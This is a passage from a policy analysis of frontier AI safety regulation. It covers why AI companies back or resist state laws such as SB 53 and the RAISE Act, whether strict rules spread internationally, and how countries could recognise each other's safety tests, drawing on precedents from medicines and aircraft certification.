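Several importers would have far more bargaining power as a group. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce roughly 30 percent of the world's output, somewhat more than the United States. In the example above, the developer would earn about $2.4 billion a year from them and would be very unlikely to give that up to avoid a $50 million test. All six helped found the international network of safety institutes, so their testers already have a way to work together.

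The group would gain most by running one test instead of six. Six separate two-week tests would take 12 weeks in sequence. If they ran at the same time, the developer would need staff to support six teams and might receive conflicting demands. CEPA warns of such a patchwork of overlapping evaluations. In a shared test, Britain could lead the testing for cyberattack risks, for example, while another member led the testing for biological weapons risks. Each country could still decide what to do with the results.

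The arrangement would be fragile at first, because a member could leave in return for earlier access to a new model. To reduce that risk, each country could pass a law that took effect only when members that together had a minimum share of the world economy, perhaps 15 percent, had passed similar ones. No country would then have to go first and face the companies alone. The group would reach that minimum immediately if the EU joined, but the other five would fall a little short without it.

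Even a large group of importing countries could not force the US government to let American companies sell to them, and another directive like June's could cut off every member at once. Acting together would make it much more expensive for a developer to leave their markets, but it would protect them from the US government only to the extent that the government cared about the lost sales.

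## Why do AI companies support or oppose such rules?

Most leading AI companies accept rules that resemble what they already do and resist rules that let outsiders stop a release. Anthropic has been the main exception, but only since 2026. Complying with safety rules takes time and money, but the rules can also protect a careful company from less careful rivals, unpredictable officials and conflicting state laws.

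### Sharing the cost of caution

A company that holds back a model for testing can lose customers to a company that doesn't. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) gives a parallel from the car industry. In 1956 Ford offered seat belts for $9, but its safety campaign gave it no competitive edge. Once federal law required belts in every new car, no carmaker could undercut a rival by leaving them out.

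Senator Scott Wiener's office made a similar case for California's SB 53, saying it would turn companies' voluntary commitments into a "level playing field". Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. It already published a safety framework, so the law would require little change from it and would stop competitors from quietly abandoning theirs. CSIS likewise found that modest state bills that mirror industry practice have become law, while the heaviest have failed. The incentive to hold competitors to practices a company already follows explains support for publishing frameworks and test results better than support for a government power to block deployment.

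### Predictable rules, and fewer of them

Companies also want to know the rules before they plan a launch. In June 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions with few published standards, which left companies dealing with personalities and politics as much as policy. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month but had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

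OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of "government access process" should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company also said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for future releases. OpenAI had proposed compulsory government testing three weeks earlier, so its objection was to improvised control rather than to testing itself.

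A White House official later told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This does little to help a company plan a launch, because officials who deny that an approval process exists cannot publish its criteria or deadline.

A single national law would make planning easier still, and OpenAI has sought one for years. In opposing SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should handle national security risks. A year later, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California on OpenAI's behalf to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. By 2026 OpenAI was recommending "reverse federalism", in which states develop similar laws and Congress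 then replaces them with a federal law based on their common parts. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that industry lobbyists urged Illinois legislators to help build a "de facto" national standard in this way.

Lawyers disagree about how much trouble the state laws cause. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) treats the three laws as similar enough to form a national standard already. For a developer that complies with California's law, the main extra burden is the Illinois audit. Fear of what the next state might add is therefore probably a stronger reason to want a federal law than the cost of complying with the existing state laws.

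### Trust, sales and liability

Passing a recognised test or joining a recognised scheme can reassure customers and regulators. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies get if they prove compliance another way. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

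The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including most of the leading Western developers. Many of the other signatories are small developers to whom the safety chapter does not apply. xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. Meta refused to sign because, its global affairs chief Joel Kaplan said, the Code created "legal uncertainties" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

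Signing the EU's code of practice is weak evidence that a company supports the rules, because the AI Act binds the company whether or not it signs. Google and OpenAI signed the code, which makes it easier to comply with the existing law, but they had opposed California's SB 1047 while it could still be stopped.

Testing could also help a company in court. Arbel points out that widely adopted safety practices can become the standard of "reasonable care" by which courts judge negligence, so a developer that had followed them would have a better defence than one that had ignored them. The companies have not openly asked for immunity in return for accepting rules. In its blueprint, OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", and in 2024 Anthropic wanted courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan after a catastrophe. OpenAI's proposal to keep unevaluated frontier models off federal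 computers has a clearer commercial benefit, because it would make testing a condition of selling to the government.

### What companies resist

Delay is the most obvious drawback for companies, which is why OpenAI wants a legal deadline for government testers. Companies also worry about disclosing secrets. Late changes to SB 53 let them redact trade secrets from safety reports, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Legislators also replaced public disclosure of risks from companies' internal use of their models with confidential summaries for the state. Some secrecy protects the public too, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, but secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims.

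A more substantial objection is that the standards are uncertain. In a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) said its leaders had spent months refining its own safety policy, but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. It feared that state officials would require measures that did not work. Opponents of the Illinois bill made a similar complaint about audits. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*, said the audit duty was impossible to meet on the bill's timetable. Her trade association, NetChoice (2026), added that neither companies nor auditors could measure terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk". *Show Your Work*, by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reported that other trade groups said no certified auditors or settled methods existed, but found the argument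 weak.

California's experience suggests that companies objected to more than the shortage of auditors. In July 2025 legislators added yearly audits to SB 53 but postponed them until 2030 to give the new profession time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September they had removed the audits to satisfy opponents. If companies had objected only to the lack of auditors, a delay of more than four years should have met most of their concerns.

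Finally, officials could use their power over releases for political ends. Anthropic raised this danger in 2024, warning that the "political agenda" of the new state agency proposed in SB 1047 might harm developers. The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 made the danger more concrete, but the company still supports letting officials block releases within limits set by statute.

### The campaigns over state bills

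Leading AI developers disagreed over SB 1047 in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* records that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favour it after amendments. In a July letter, Anthropic had asked California to drop the new agency and most enforcement that would happen before any harm occurred. The legislature accepted many but not all of its proposals, and on 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain.

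Opponents mainly argued that the bill would hurt California's economy. Google said it would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter with the investor Y Combinator warning that vague language could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters. OpenAI predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave. We can't judge from SB 53 whether they would have left, because it is much less demanding than the bill Newsom vetoed.

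Companies could oppose rules through trade groups instead of under their own names. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to trade groups that did, though a member may disagree with its group. Companies leaving public opposition to trade groups could also explain why those groups often sound more hostile than the developers.

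Lobbying also weakened the bills that passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered.

New York's RAISE Act lost more of its original requirements. The version the legislature passed required yearly outside audits and banned large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The ban would have set a legal limit on how dangerous a released model could be, which no American state law now does. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that in December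 2025, amid intense lobbying, Governor Hochul proposed replacing nearly the whole text with that of California's law. The final law contains neither the audits nor the ban.

Industry pressure may not fully explain Governor Hochul's changes to New York's RAISE Act. Groups including the American Innovators Network, which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, had fought the bill, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. But sources cited in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* said that her changes went further than New York's own technology lobby had requested.

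Illinois kept its audits with the support of Anthropic and OpenAI. This was a real change for OpenAI, which argued in 2024 that states should leave frontier safety to the federal government. The change was limited, though, because the Illinois auditor cannot stop a release.

### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic has moved further than its competitors toward supporting such rules. In 2024 it wanted the state to punish companies for failing to publish or follow their own safety plans, but not to decide what the plans should contain. It also asked for 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours. By 2026 it had backed the Illinois law, which requires yearly outside audits. Anthropic's *Policy* argues that transparency alone cannot protect the public from the most serious risks, and Anthropic's June 2026 framework would let governments block dangerous models.

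Anthropic wrote in 2024 that prescriptive enforcement might suit a more mature industry with established best practices. Testing methods have improved since then, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's own evidence suggest that the industry is still far from mature. The danger has grown more than testing has improved, and Anthropic cites the thousands of vulnerabilities that Mythos found.

The change may also serve the company's interests. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court, and that it has used its support for regulation to distinguish itself from competitors. These interests don't rule out sincere support. The proposal would expose Anthropic to fines and blocked releases, which is some evidence of sincerity, but a better test will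 be whether the company supports a bill with these powers when one is close to passing.

### Would the rules keep competitors out?

The fight over SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with the argument, often made by critics of regulation, that large developers want rules only they can afford. Such rules would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Opponents said that compliance costs could cripple start-ups, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), but the bill applied mainly to models that cost over $100 million to train. The largest developers would have borne most of the burden, and most of them opposed the bill. The blog post *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* asked whether people who had predicted that the bill would give OpenAI a monopoly would withdraw the claim now that OpenAI opposed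 it. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, investors who spoke for start-ups, also owned stakes in OpenAI.

Later changes to the thresholds also favoured smaller companies. California raised the revenue threshold for its main duties from $100 million to $500 million. New York dropped a clause covering distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing, which could have applied to low-cost imitators of the leading models. A large developer that wanted to keep out competitors would have opposed both changes.

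Compliance costs are harder to judge because public estimates are scarce. OpenAI disclosed part of one of these costs when it launched GPT-5.6. It used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on Nvidia's A100 chip, for automated attacks on the model's safeguards. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. This excludes staff, outside testers and lost sales, and OpenAI would probably have done much of this work without a law.

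To see how a fixed cost affects companies of different sizes, suppose that meeting all of a large developer's duties costs $20 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Cost under a $500 million threshold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $490 million | None | 0% |
| $510 million | $20 million | 3.9% |
| $5 billion | $20 million | 0.4% |
| $50 billion | $20 million | 0.04% |

The threshold protects the smallest company completely, but a company that grew from $490 million to $510 million in revenue would gain nothing, because the new duties would cost it the extra $20 million. A legislature could soften this jump by phasing in the duties or paying for some of the tests. New York also charges developers for its new office, and splitting that cost equally would burden a company just above the threshold far more than splitting it by revenue. Even so, $20 million is small compared with the cost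 of training a frontier model, which is a much bigger obstacle to new competitors.

The charge is stronger when rules affect open-weight models. Rules that require developers to monitor users or withdraw a model favor companies that sell hosted access, because a developer that has published its weights can do neither. OpenAI's proposed ban on unevaluated models in government would exclude any open-weight model that nobody had submitted for testing, including free Chinese models that compete with its own. But open weights pose a real safety problem, so a rule can be justified even if it helps the companies that propose it. Governments could reduce the commercial advantage by having public institutes test open-weight models for free. Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, signed the Code of Practice, so developers of open-weight models don't always see safety rules as a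 threat.

So far there is more evidence that industry lobbying has weakened rules than that it has turned them into barriers. California and New York dropped proposed audit requirements, which would have cost large developers money and exposed their failures.

### Rivals at home and abroad

A rule's value to a company depends on which of its rivals must also follow it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two American developers would each test a new model for a month even without a law, and that each would lose $100 million of business to rivals that did not wait. Company A sells expensive hosted models and would lose $70 million to American rivals, $10 million to Chinese rivals in the United States and $20 million to Chinese rivals abroad. Company B sells cheaper models and would lose $20 million to American rivals, $30 million to Chinese rivals in the United States and $50 million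 to Chinese rivals abroad.

| Who must test | Company A's loss | Company B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | $100 million | $100 million |
| All American developers | $30 million | $80 million |
| All American developers, and anyone selling in the United States | $20 million | $50 million |
| Every developer in every country | None | None |

Company A has good reason to support a national law even if China does nothing. Company B gains little from a law that binds only American developers and would care much more about binding foreign ones. A third company would skip the test if it could. It loses nothing without a law, so it would prefer that no country have one, unless it valued a law's other benefits, such as predictability. Every company would gain most from a rule that bound only its rivals.

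Company statements fit this pattern fairly well. In his 2025 letter, Lehane argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey Californian law and would benefit if it burdened their American competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI now pair their proposals for American safety rules with calls for tighter controls on advanced chips, which would slow Chinese developers without requiring China to adopt any rules. OpenAI has also shown interest in rules that reach beyond the United States. At the G7 summit in June 2026, AI executives talked with President Trump about what Lehane described as a possible global forum for AI standards.

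## Do strict national rules spread to other countries?

Rules that codify what leading AI companies already do have spread quickly since 2023, but stricter rules have not. When one country tests a model, people elsewhere often benefit because they use the same model. A waiting period is much less likely to spread, because a company can launch earlier in other countries.

### Two routes

People who hope a strict rule will spread usually point to the Brussels effect. Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU could shape other countries' markets without their governments' cooperation. Companies may apply the strictest rule everywhere because that costs less than making separate versions of a product. Other governments may also copy the rule into their own law.

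The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, spread through both companies' practices and other countries' laws. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) reports that 58 percent of popular websites gave Americans the GDPR rights to erase their data and to take it elsewhere. Six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, soon adopted similar rules. But even this well-known example was only a partial success, since 42 percent of the websites did not offer Americans both rights.

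Companies that already follow a foreign rule may lobby for it at home, so that local competitors bear the same cost. Siegmann and Anderljung note that American and Californian rules have often spread this way, but the only EU example they know of is an environmental management scheme. Copying a law doesn't guarantee that it will have much effect. More than a dozen countries adopted versions of the EU's 1985 rules on liability for faulty products, though those rules had led to little significant litigation even in the EU.

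### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for a government to regulate the world in this way. It needs a large market, a capable regulator and the political will to make strict rules. The people or companies it regulates must not be able to escape the rules by moving, and companies must find it unattractive to make separate versions of the product for different markets.

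The EU meets the first condition. Siegmann and Anderljung put its share of the world AI market at 15 percent or more, and a few multinational companies dominate the industry. Britain, with about 3 percent of the world economy, has much less influence of this kind.

The EU's regulatory capacity is weaker. The AI Office has only 72 people working on AI regulation and safety. If companies think a regulator will not notice violations, they may ignore its rules even in its own market, and then there is no compliance to spread to other countries.

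The EU's rules are the strictest outside China on paper, since they cover more models and more kinds of harm than the American state laws. But they let a developer release a model without waiting for official approval. Even if every company followed these rules worldwide, other countries would get better self-assessment by developers and perhaps some outside evaluation, but they would not get a government test.

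The fourth condition mostly holds. Consumers will not leave the EU over which AI models are available there, and a developer that offers a model in the EU must meet the EU's safety duties wherever it trained the model. Business customers are more mobile, because an international company can move some of its work to an office outside the EU. Developers can also withhold a product from the EU, as Meta did with some of its Llama models.

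### One evaluation, several sets of safeguards

Bradford thinks the last condition, whether companies can split a product, best explains which rules spread. For software, Siegmann and Anderljung ask how early in development the versions have to separate. An early split, such as training on different data, is expensive because the company has to build and maintain two systems. A late split can be very cheap. For example, when Europe tightened its rules on driver assistance, Tesla restricted Autopilot there with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

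A developer doesn't need to evaluate a model's capabilities separately for each country. The EU's Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, according to METR's (2026) comparison of frontier AI laws. If they find that the model can break into company networks, the finding applies to the same model in every country, so the developer pays for the evaluation once, however many countries it sells in.

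Many safeguards are separate software around the model, so a developer could vary them by region. For example, it could block more biology questions in Europe than in America by checking where each customer is. Siegmann and Anderljung expected such checks to be cheap, as long as regulators accepted a reasonable effort, such as looking at internet addresses. Location is much easier to check than nationality, which the US directive of June 2026 depended on. If safeguards differ by region, testing the European ones gives little evidence of how well Americans are protected.

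Simplifying Siegmann and Anderljung's condition, a developer will offer one version everywhere if:

Cost of keeping two versions > sales lost abroad + cost of extending the measure abroad

The table applies this to four measures that a strict country might require. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Cost of two versions | Sales lost abroad | Cost of extending it | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
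| Remove dangerous biology from the training data | $1 billion | $200 million | None | One version everywhere |
| Add a filter that few customers notice | $5 million | $1 million | $2 million | One version everywhere |
| Add a filter that also blocks some legitimate research | $5 million | $200 million | $10 million | Two versions |
| Wait 30 days before release | $1 million | $300 million | None | Launch abroad first |

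The first measure spreads because developers would otherwise need a second training run. The strict filter and the waiting period apply only in the country that requires them, because developers can easily avoid them elsewhere and save a lot by doing so.

Concern for their reputation could lead companies to apply one country's strict rules everywhere. Bradford points out that some companies cannot risk suggesting that they care less about customers outside Europe. A developer that refused to help Germans build a weapon but helped Americans would have trouble defending the difference. OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5 after British testing protected customers everywhere, but a company might be less willing to apply a filter worldwide if it annoyed thousands of biologists.

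Some protections are hard to confine to one country. A thief who steals a model's weights from a badly protected data centre in one country can use them in any other, so a developer has to secure every copy, wherever it is stored, to satisfy even one strict regulator. Adding safeguards only to the version of a model released in Germany would also give Germans limited protection. A criminal in Berlin could disguise their location to use the American version, and a pandemic that began in America would reach Berlin anyway.

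The calculation assumes that a product meeting the strictest rules is legal everywhere, which is false if governments make conflicting demands. For example, a British law requiring tests by AISI would have conflicted with the White House's request in September 2026.

### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, before ChatGPT appeared and before the EU had finalized the AI Act. They tentatively expected parts of the Act to spread by both routes.

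| Forecast in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The EU might add duties for general-purpose models | It did, and they have applied since August 2025 |
| Developers would probably extend some EU requirements for these models abroad | Some reuse their compliance documents; evidence that they extend stricter safeguards is thin |
| Companies would be especially likely to extend the rules for some high-risk systems, such as medical devices | Too early to judge, because the EU postponed its high-risk duties |
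| US states, notably California, might copy EU rules, but the federal government probably would not | Three states passed laws based mainly on American sources; Congress passed none |
| US legislation would not be stricter than the EU's | Correct, but a US directive took two models off the market worldwide |
| China might copy some EU rules | China regulated public chatbots in 2023, before the EU passed its Act |

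The forecast was right about the EU's direction and the limits of its influence in Washington. It also allowed for a "California effect", in which Californian rules shape federal ones, and the draft bills in Congress may yet confirm this. It dealt less with the power a government has over companies based in its own country. In June 2026 the US directive on Mythos and Fable affected Europeans within hours, although no European government had copied an American rule and Anthropic had not chosen to apply one worldwide.

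### Documents and laws that have spread

The clearest examples of companies applying one country's rules more widely are their published safety frameworks. In May 2026, according to AESOP Academy (2026), OpenAI published a framework that covers both California's SB 53 and the EU Code. Nolan's *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law* describes it as a public map from the company's practices to specific laws. AESOP Academy calls OpenAI the first major developer to satisfy both in one document, but Anthropic had done something similar months earlier. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that a single framework would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", though it did not name the EU.

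Comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks gives a small test of whether European requirements are spreading. The EU Code covers large-scale manipulation, but the American state laws do not. OpenAI's framework covers manipulation, so Americans can now read how the company handles a risk that their laws leave out. Anthropic's summary of its framework lists cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic treats Europe separately, because it may deal with manipulation in other documents.

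California's publication rules also give Europeans access to information. Under the Code, as METR explains, companies send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California requires large developers to publish theirs online. A German hospital can therefore read a risk summary because of a Californian law, even if the developer's fuller report to Brussels is confidential.

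Reusing reports saves companies money only if regulators ask for similar information. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) argues that the EU should specify a common format for evaluation summaries, so that officials in Tokyo or Canberra could use them too. He warns that without a common format, a company might have to prepare five different packages. His argument applies mainly to countries that import AI, since countries hoping to build an AI industry may want their own testing systems even if these cost more.

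The most open example of one government copying another was Governor Hochul's proposal to replace New York's RAISE Act with the text of California's law. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a requirement that companies describe their safety measures in "detail", but they lost a threshold based on computing costs. That threshold would have covered some Chinese developers whose revenue is too low for the final law to apply to them.

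Bradford expects the stricter of two competing rules to prevail when her conditions hold. New York had the stricter bill but adopted most of California's milder text. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the change as a "positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". If uniformity is the main goal, states can achieve it by copying a weak law as easily as a strong one.

A mild law can spread first and become stricter later, as legislators who copy it add requirements. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, SB 53 inspired the laws in both New York and Illinois, and Illinois then added yearly audits. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, said the state had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

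### Did one law copy another?

Similar laws don't prove a Brussels effect, because legislators may have used the same earlier source. The table shows the most likely origin of five features.

| Shared feature | Earlier source | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks in the EU Code and the three state laws | Company policies published from September 2023 | Legislators and the Code's drafters adopted company practice |
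| Compute thresholds in the EU, the three states and South Korea | President Biden's 2023 executive order | American influence, though the EU chose a lower figure |
| Catastrophe defined as over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in the three states | SB 53 | New York and Illinois copied California |
| 72 hours to report incidents in New York and Illinois | Rules on data breaches and cyberattacks; SB 1047 | Legislators borrowed a familiar deadline |
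| Outside checks in the EU Code and Illinois | Advice from researchers and campaigners | Overlapping groups of experts, rather than one law copying the other |

The evidence about safety frameworks is especially strong. According to METR, companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford study, found matching passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the safety measures it examined. Companies may have written some of these policies because they expected regulation, but they did not have to copy a finished law.

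CSIS doubts that the EU exported its model and describes the process as "coevolution", in which the same companies, researchers and campaigners advised several governments at once. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead another part of the Code and co-wrote California's expert report on frontier AI. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 was meant to carry out that report's recommendations. People like these could have carried ideas in either direction between Europe and California.

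South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP matches the American figure, not the EU's 10^25. This suggests American influence, although Korean officials might have chosen the higher figure to cover fewer companies.

A rule that went beyond existing practice and then appeared elsewhere would be better evidence that strict laws spread, but there are few examples. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included the shutdown provision from SB 1047. New York dropped its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. No other country is known to have copied the EU's clear power to withdraw a frontier model.

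Foreign influence on future changes to California's SB 53 may be easier to trace. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the act requires a yearly review of its main definitions to align them with federal or international usage. If California lowered its compute threshold to the EU's after such a review and gave alignment as the reason, the EU's influence would be clear.

### Signs of retreat

The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI systems could make the AI Act less attractive to copy, even though it does not change the rules for frontier models. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish between governments that imitate a law early and those that wait to see whether it works. Those that wait will now wait longer for results. The delay also gives other countries more time to pass laws that conflict with the EU's, which would make it harder for companies to offer one version of a product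 everywhere.

California's separate law on labelling AI-generated content shows what can go wrong when a government coordinates with the EU. According to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*, California postponed the start of its law from January to 2 August 2026, when a similar EU duty was set to begin. The EU then proposed delaying its own duty until 2027, so California had to choose between going first and postponing again. This dilemma is the clearest known effect of the EU's delays on another government, though it concerns labels rather than dangerous capabilities.

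The US government has tried to discourage state AI laws. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules. On 11 December, President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), and Illinois followed in July 2026. Federal pressure did not stop states from legislating. It may have encouraged them to choose mild, similar laws, but industry pressure could also explain that.

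Pressure on foreign governments could matter more, because they have to worry about tariffs and access to American chips. A government thinking of copying the EU's rules might expect threats like those Trump made in 2025 over digital taxes and rules, although those did not concern safety tests. In Bradford's theory, market forces spread EU rules without any coercion by the EU, but another powerful government can still use coercion to discourage countries from following the EU.

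### A race to laxer rules

The opposite prediction is that strict countries will drive companies away and governments will weaken their laws to keep them. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers might move development to places with weaker rules, and that avoiding safety requirements could become a competitive advantage. The argument is plausible, but the article gives no actual cases.

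Relocation by developers would be the most direct evidence. Moving makes sense only if it frees the company from the rules. A developer that moved its laboratory from Paris to Dubai would still have to meet the EU's duties to sell its models in Europe. Rules about training or internal use would give developers a stronger reason to move, because a government can usually enforce these only on its own territory.

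Data centre locations are harder to interpret. If a company moved a planned site from California to Nevada after a new safety law, it might have been looking for cheaper land and electricity. Researchers would need to compare similar projects before and after the law, or find evidence in company documents that safety rules were the reason.

Launch dates are the easiest evidence to collect. Launches in 2027 will be more informative than earlier ones, because past delays in the EU mainly concerned privacy and competition law, and the Commission could not enforce the EU's safety duties on developers until August 2026. If developers regularly released their most capable models in Europe a month late and blamed the safety duties, that would support the prediction. Such delays would also reduce the pressure on developers to meet European standards elsewhere.

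Governments could also race to the bottom without any company moving, if they weakened their laws for fear that companies would leave. Britain's reluctance to require tests fits this pattern, since Reynolds openly worried about losing access to frontier models. New York's case is less clear, because copying California gave companies consistent rules as well as lighter duties.

Strict rules could spread to other countries or start a race to loosen theirs, depending on what the rules require. Once a company has produced evaluations and published reports for one country, it can use them in others at little extra expense, so a strict country can improve them for everyone. Limits on training or internal use are more likely to start a race, because a company can avoid them by moving abroad and still sell its model in the country it left.

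## How can a safety test passed in one country count in another?

A country can accept the results of a foreign safety test and still decide for itself whether the model is safe enough. Medicines regulators have worked this way for decades. This approach would suit frontier AI better than accepting foreign approvals outright, because governments disagree about how much risk to tolerate. No two governments have publicly agreed to accept each other's frontier AI tests. Government testing institutes have run joint exercises, however, and found that competent teams can get quite different results from the same model.

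Three older agreements show what countries can share and what they tend to keep.

| Precedent | What set it off | How long it took | What each country kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common test methods for medicines | Companies had to repeat similar studies for each market | Talks began in 1990 and produced common trial rules in 1996 and a common application format in 2000 | The decision to approve a drug |
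| US–EU recognition of aircraft certification | A new EU agency took over from national authorities in 2003 | The two sides signed in 2008, and the agreement took effect in 2011 | Its own certificate and the right to ground aircraft |
| Basel minimum rules for banks | Bank failures in 1974, then the debt crisis of the 1980s | A committee formed in 1974 and agreed the first rules in 1988 | Lawmaking, enforcement and the freedom to be stricter |

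### Common technical standards

Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and governments responded with stricter drug laws that differed from country to country. By the 1980s a company often had to repeat similar studies to sell one drug in Europe, Japan and the United States. In April 1990 regulators and industry groups from all three set up a body, now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), to agree on how companies should produce and present evidence.

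Each regulator still judges that evidence for itself and does not have to follow another's decision. In June 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Six months later the European Medicines Agency's expert committee looked at the same main trials, so the company did not have to run separate ones for Europe, and recommended refusing the drug.

AI regulators could divide the work in the same way. They could agree on how to test whether a model helps a novice grow a dangerous virus, and each could decide how much help is too much. A country could also join later, as China's drug regulator joined the ICH in 2017. But AI regulators would have to move much faster than the ICH, which took 20 years to make its first major amendment to the trial rules and finished rewriting them only in January 2025.

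General standards bodies are also slow. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually takes about three years to produce a standard. Its 2023 standard on managing AI covers how an organisation runs its AI work, so a company can be certified without anyone checking whether its models help with weapons. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, and they missed their 2025 deadline. The request did not cover general-purpose models, for which the EU relies on its Code of Practice.

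The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses CAISI, has come closer to standardising the tests themselves. In February NIST (2026) reported that CAISI had opened draft best practices for automated benchmark tests to public comment. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes a similar plan to work with developers on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", and adds that AISI is not seeking to make them compulsory. Starting with guidance makes sense while methods are changing quickly, because institutes can revise it in weeks. Legislatures can later write the settled parts into law.

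### Mutual recognition

The United States and the EU rely on each other's checks of new aircraft instead of repeating them in full. The United States used to have separate agreements with individual European countries, but the two sides needed a single agreement after a new European agency, EASA, took over certifying aircraft designs in 2003.

The authority in the manufacturer's home market examines a new aircraft design in full. For Boeing this is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and for Airbus it is EASA. The other authority reviews selected points, such as unusual technology or areas where its rules differ, and then issues its own certificate.

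This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and EASA accepted it later that month. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software acting on faulty data from a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. EASA had relied on the FAA, which had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

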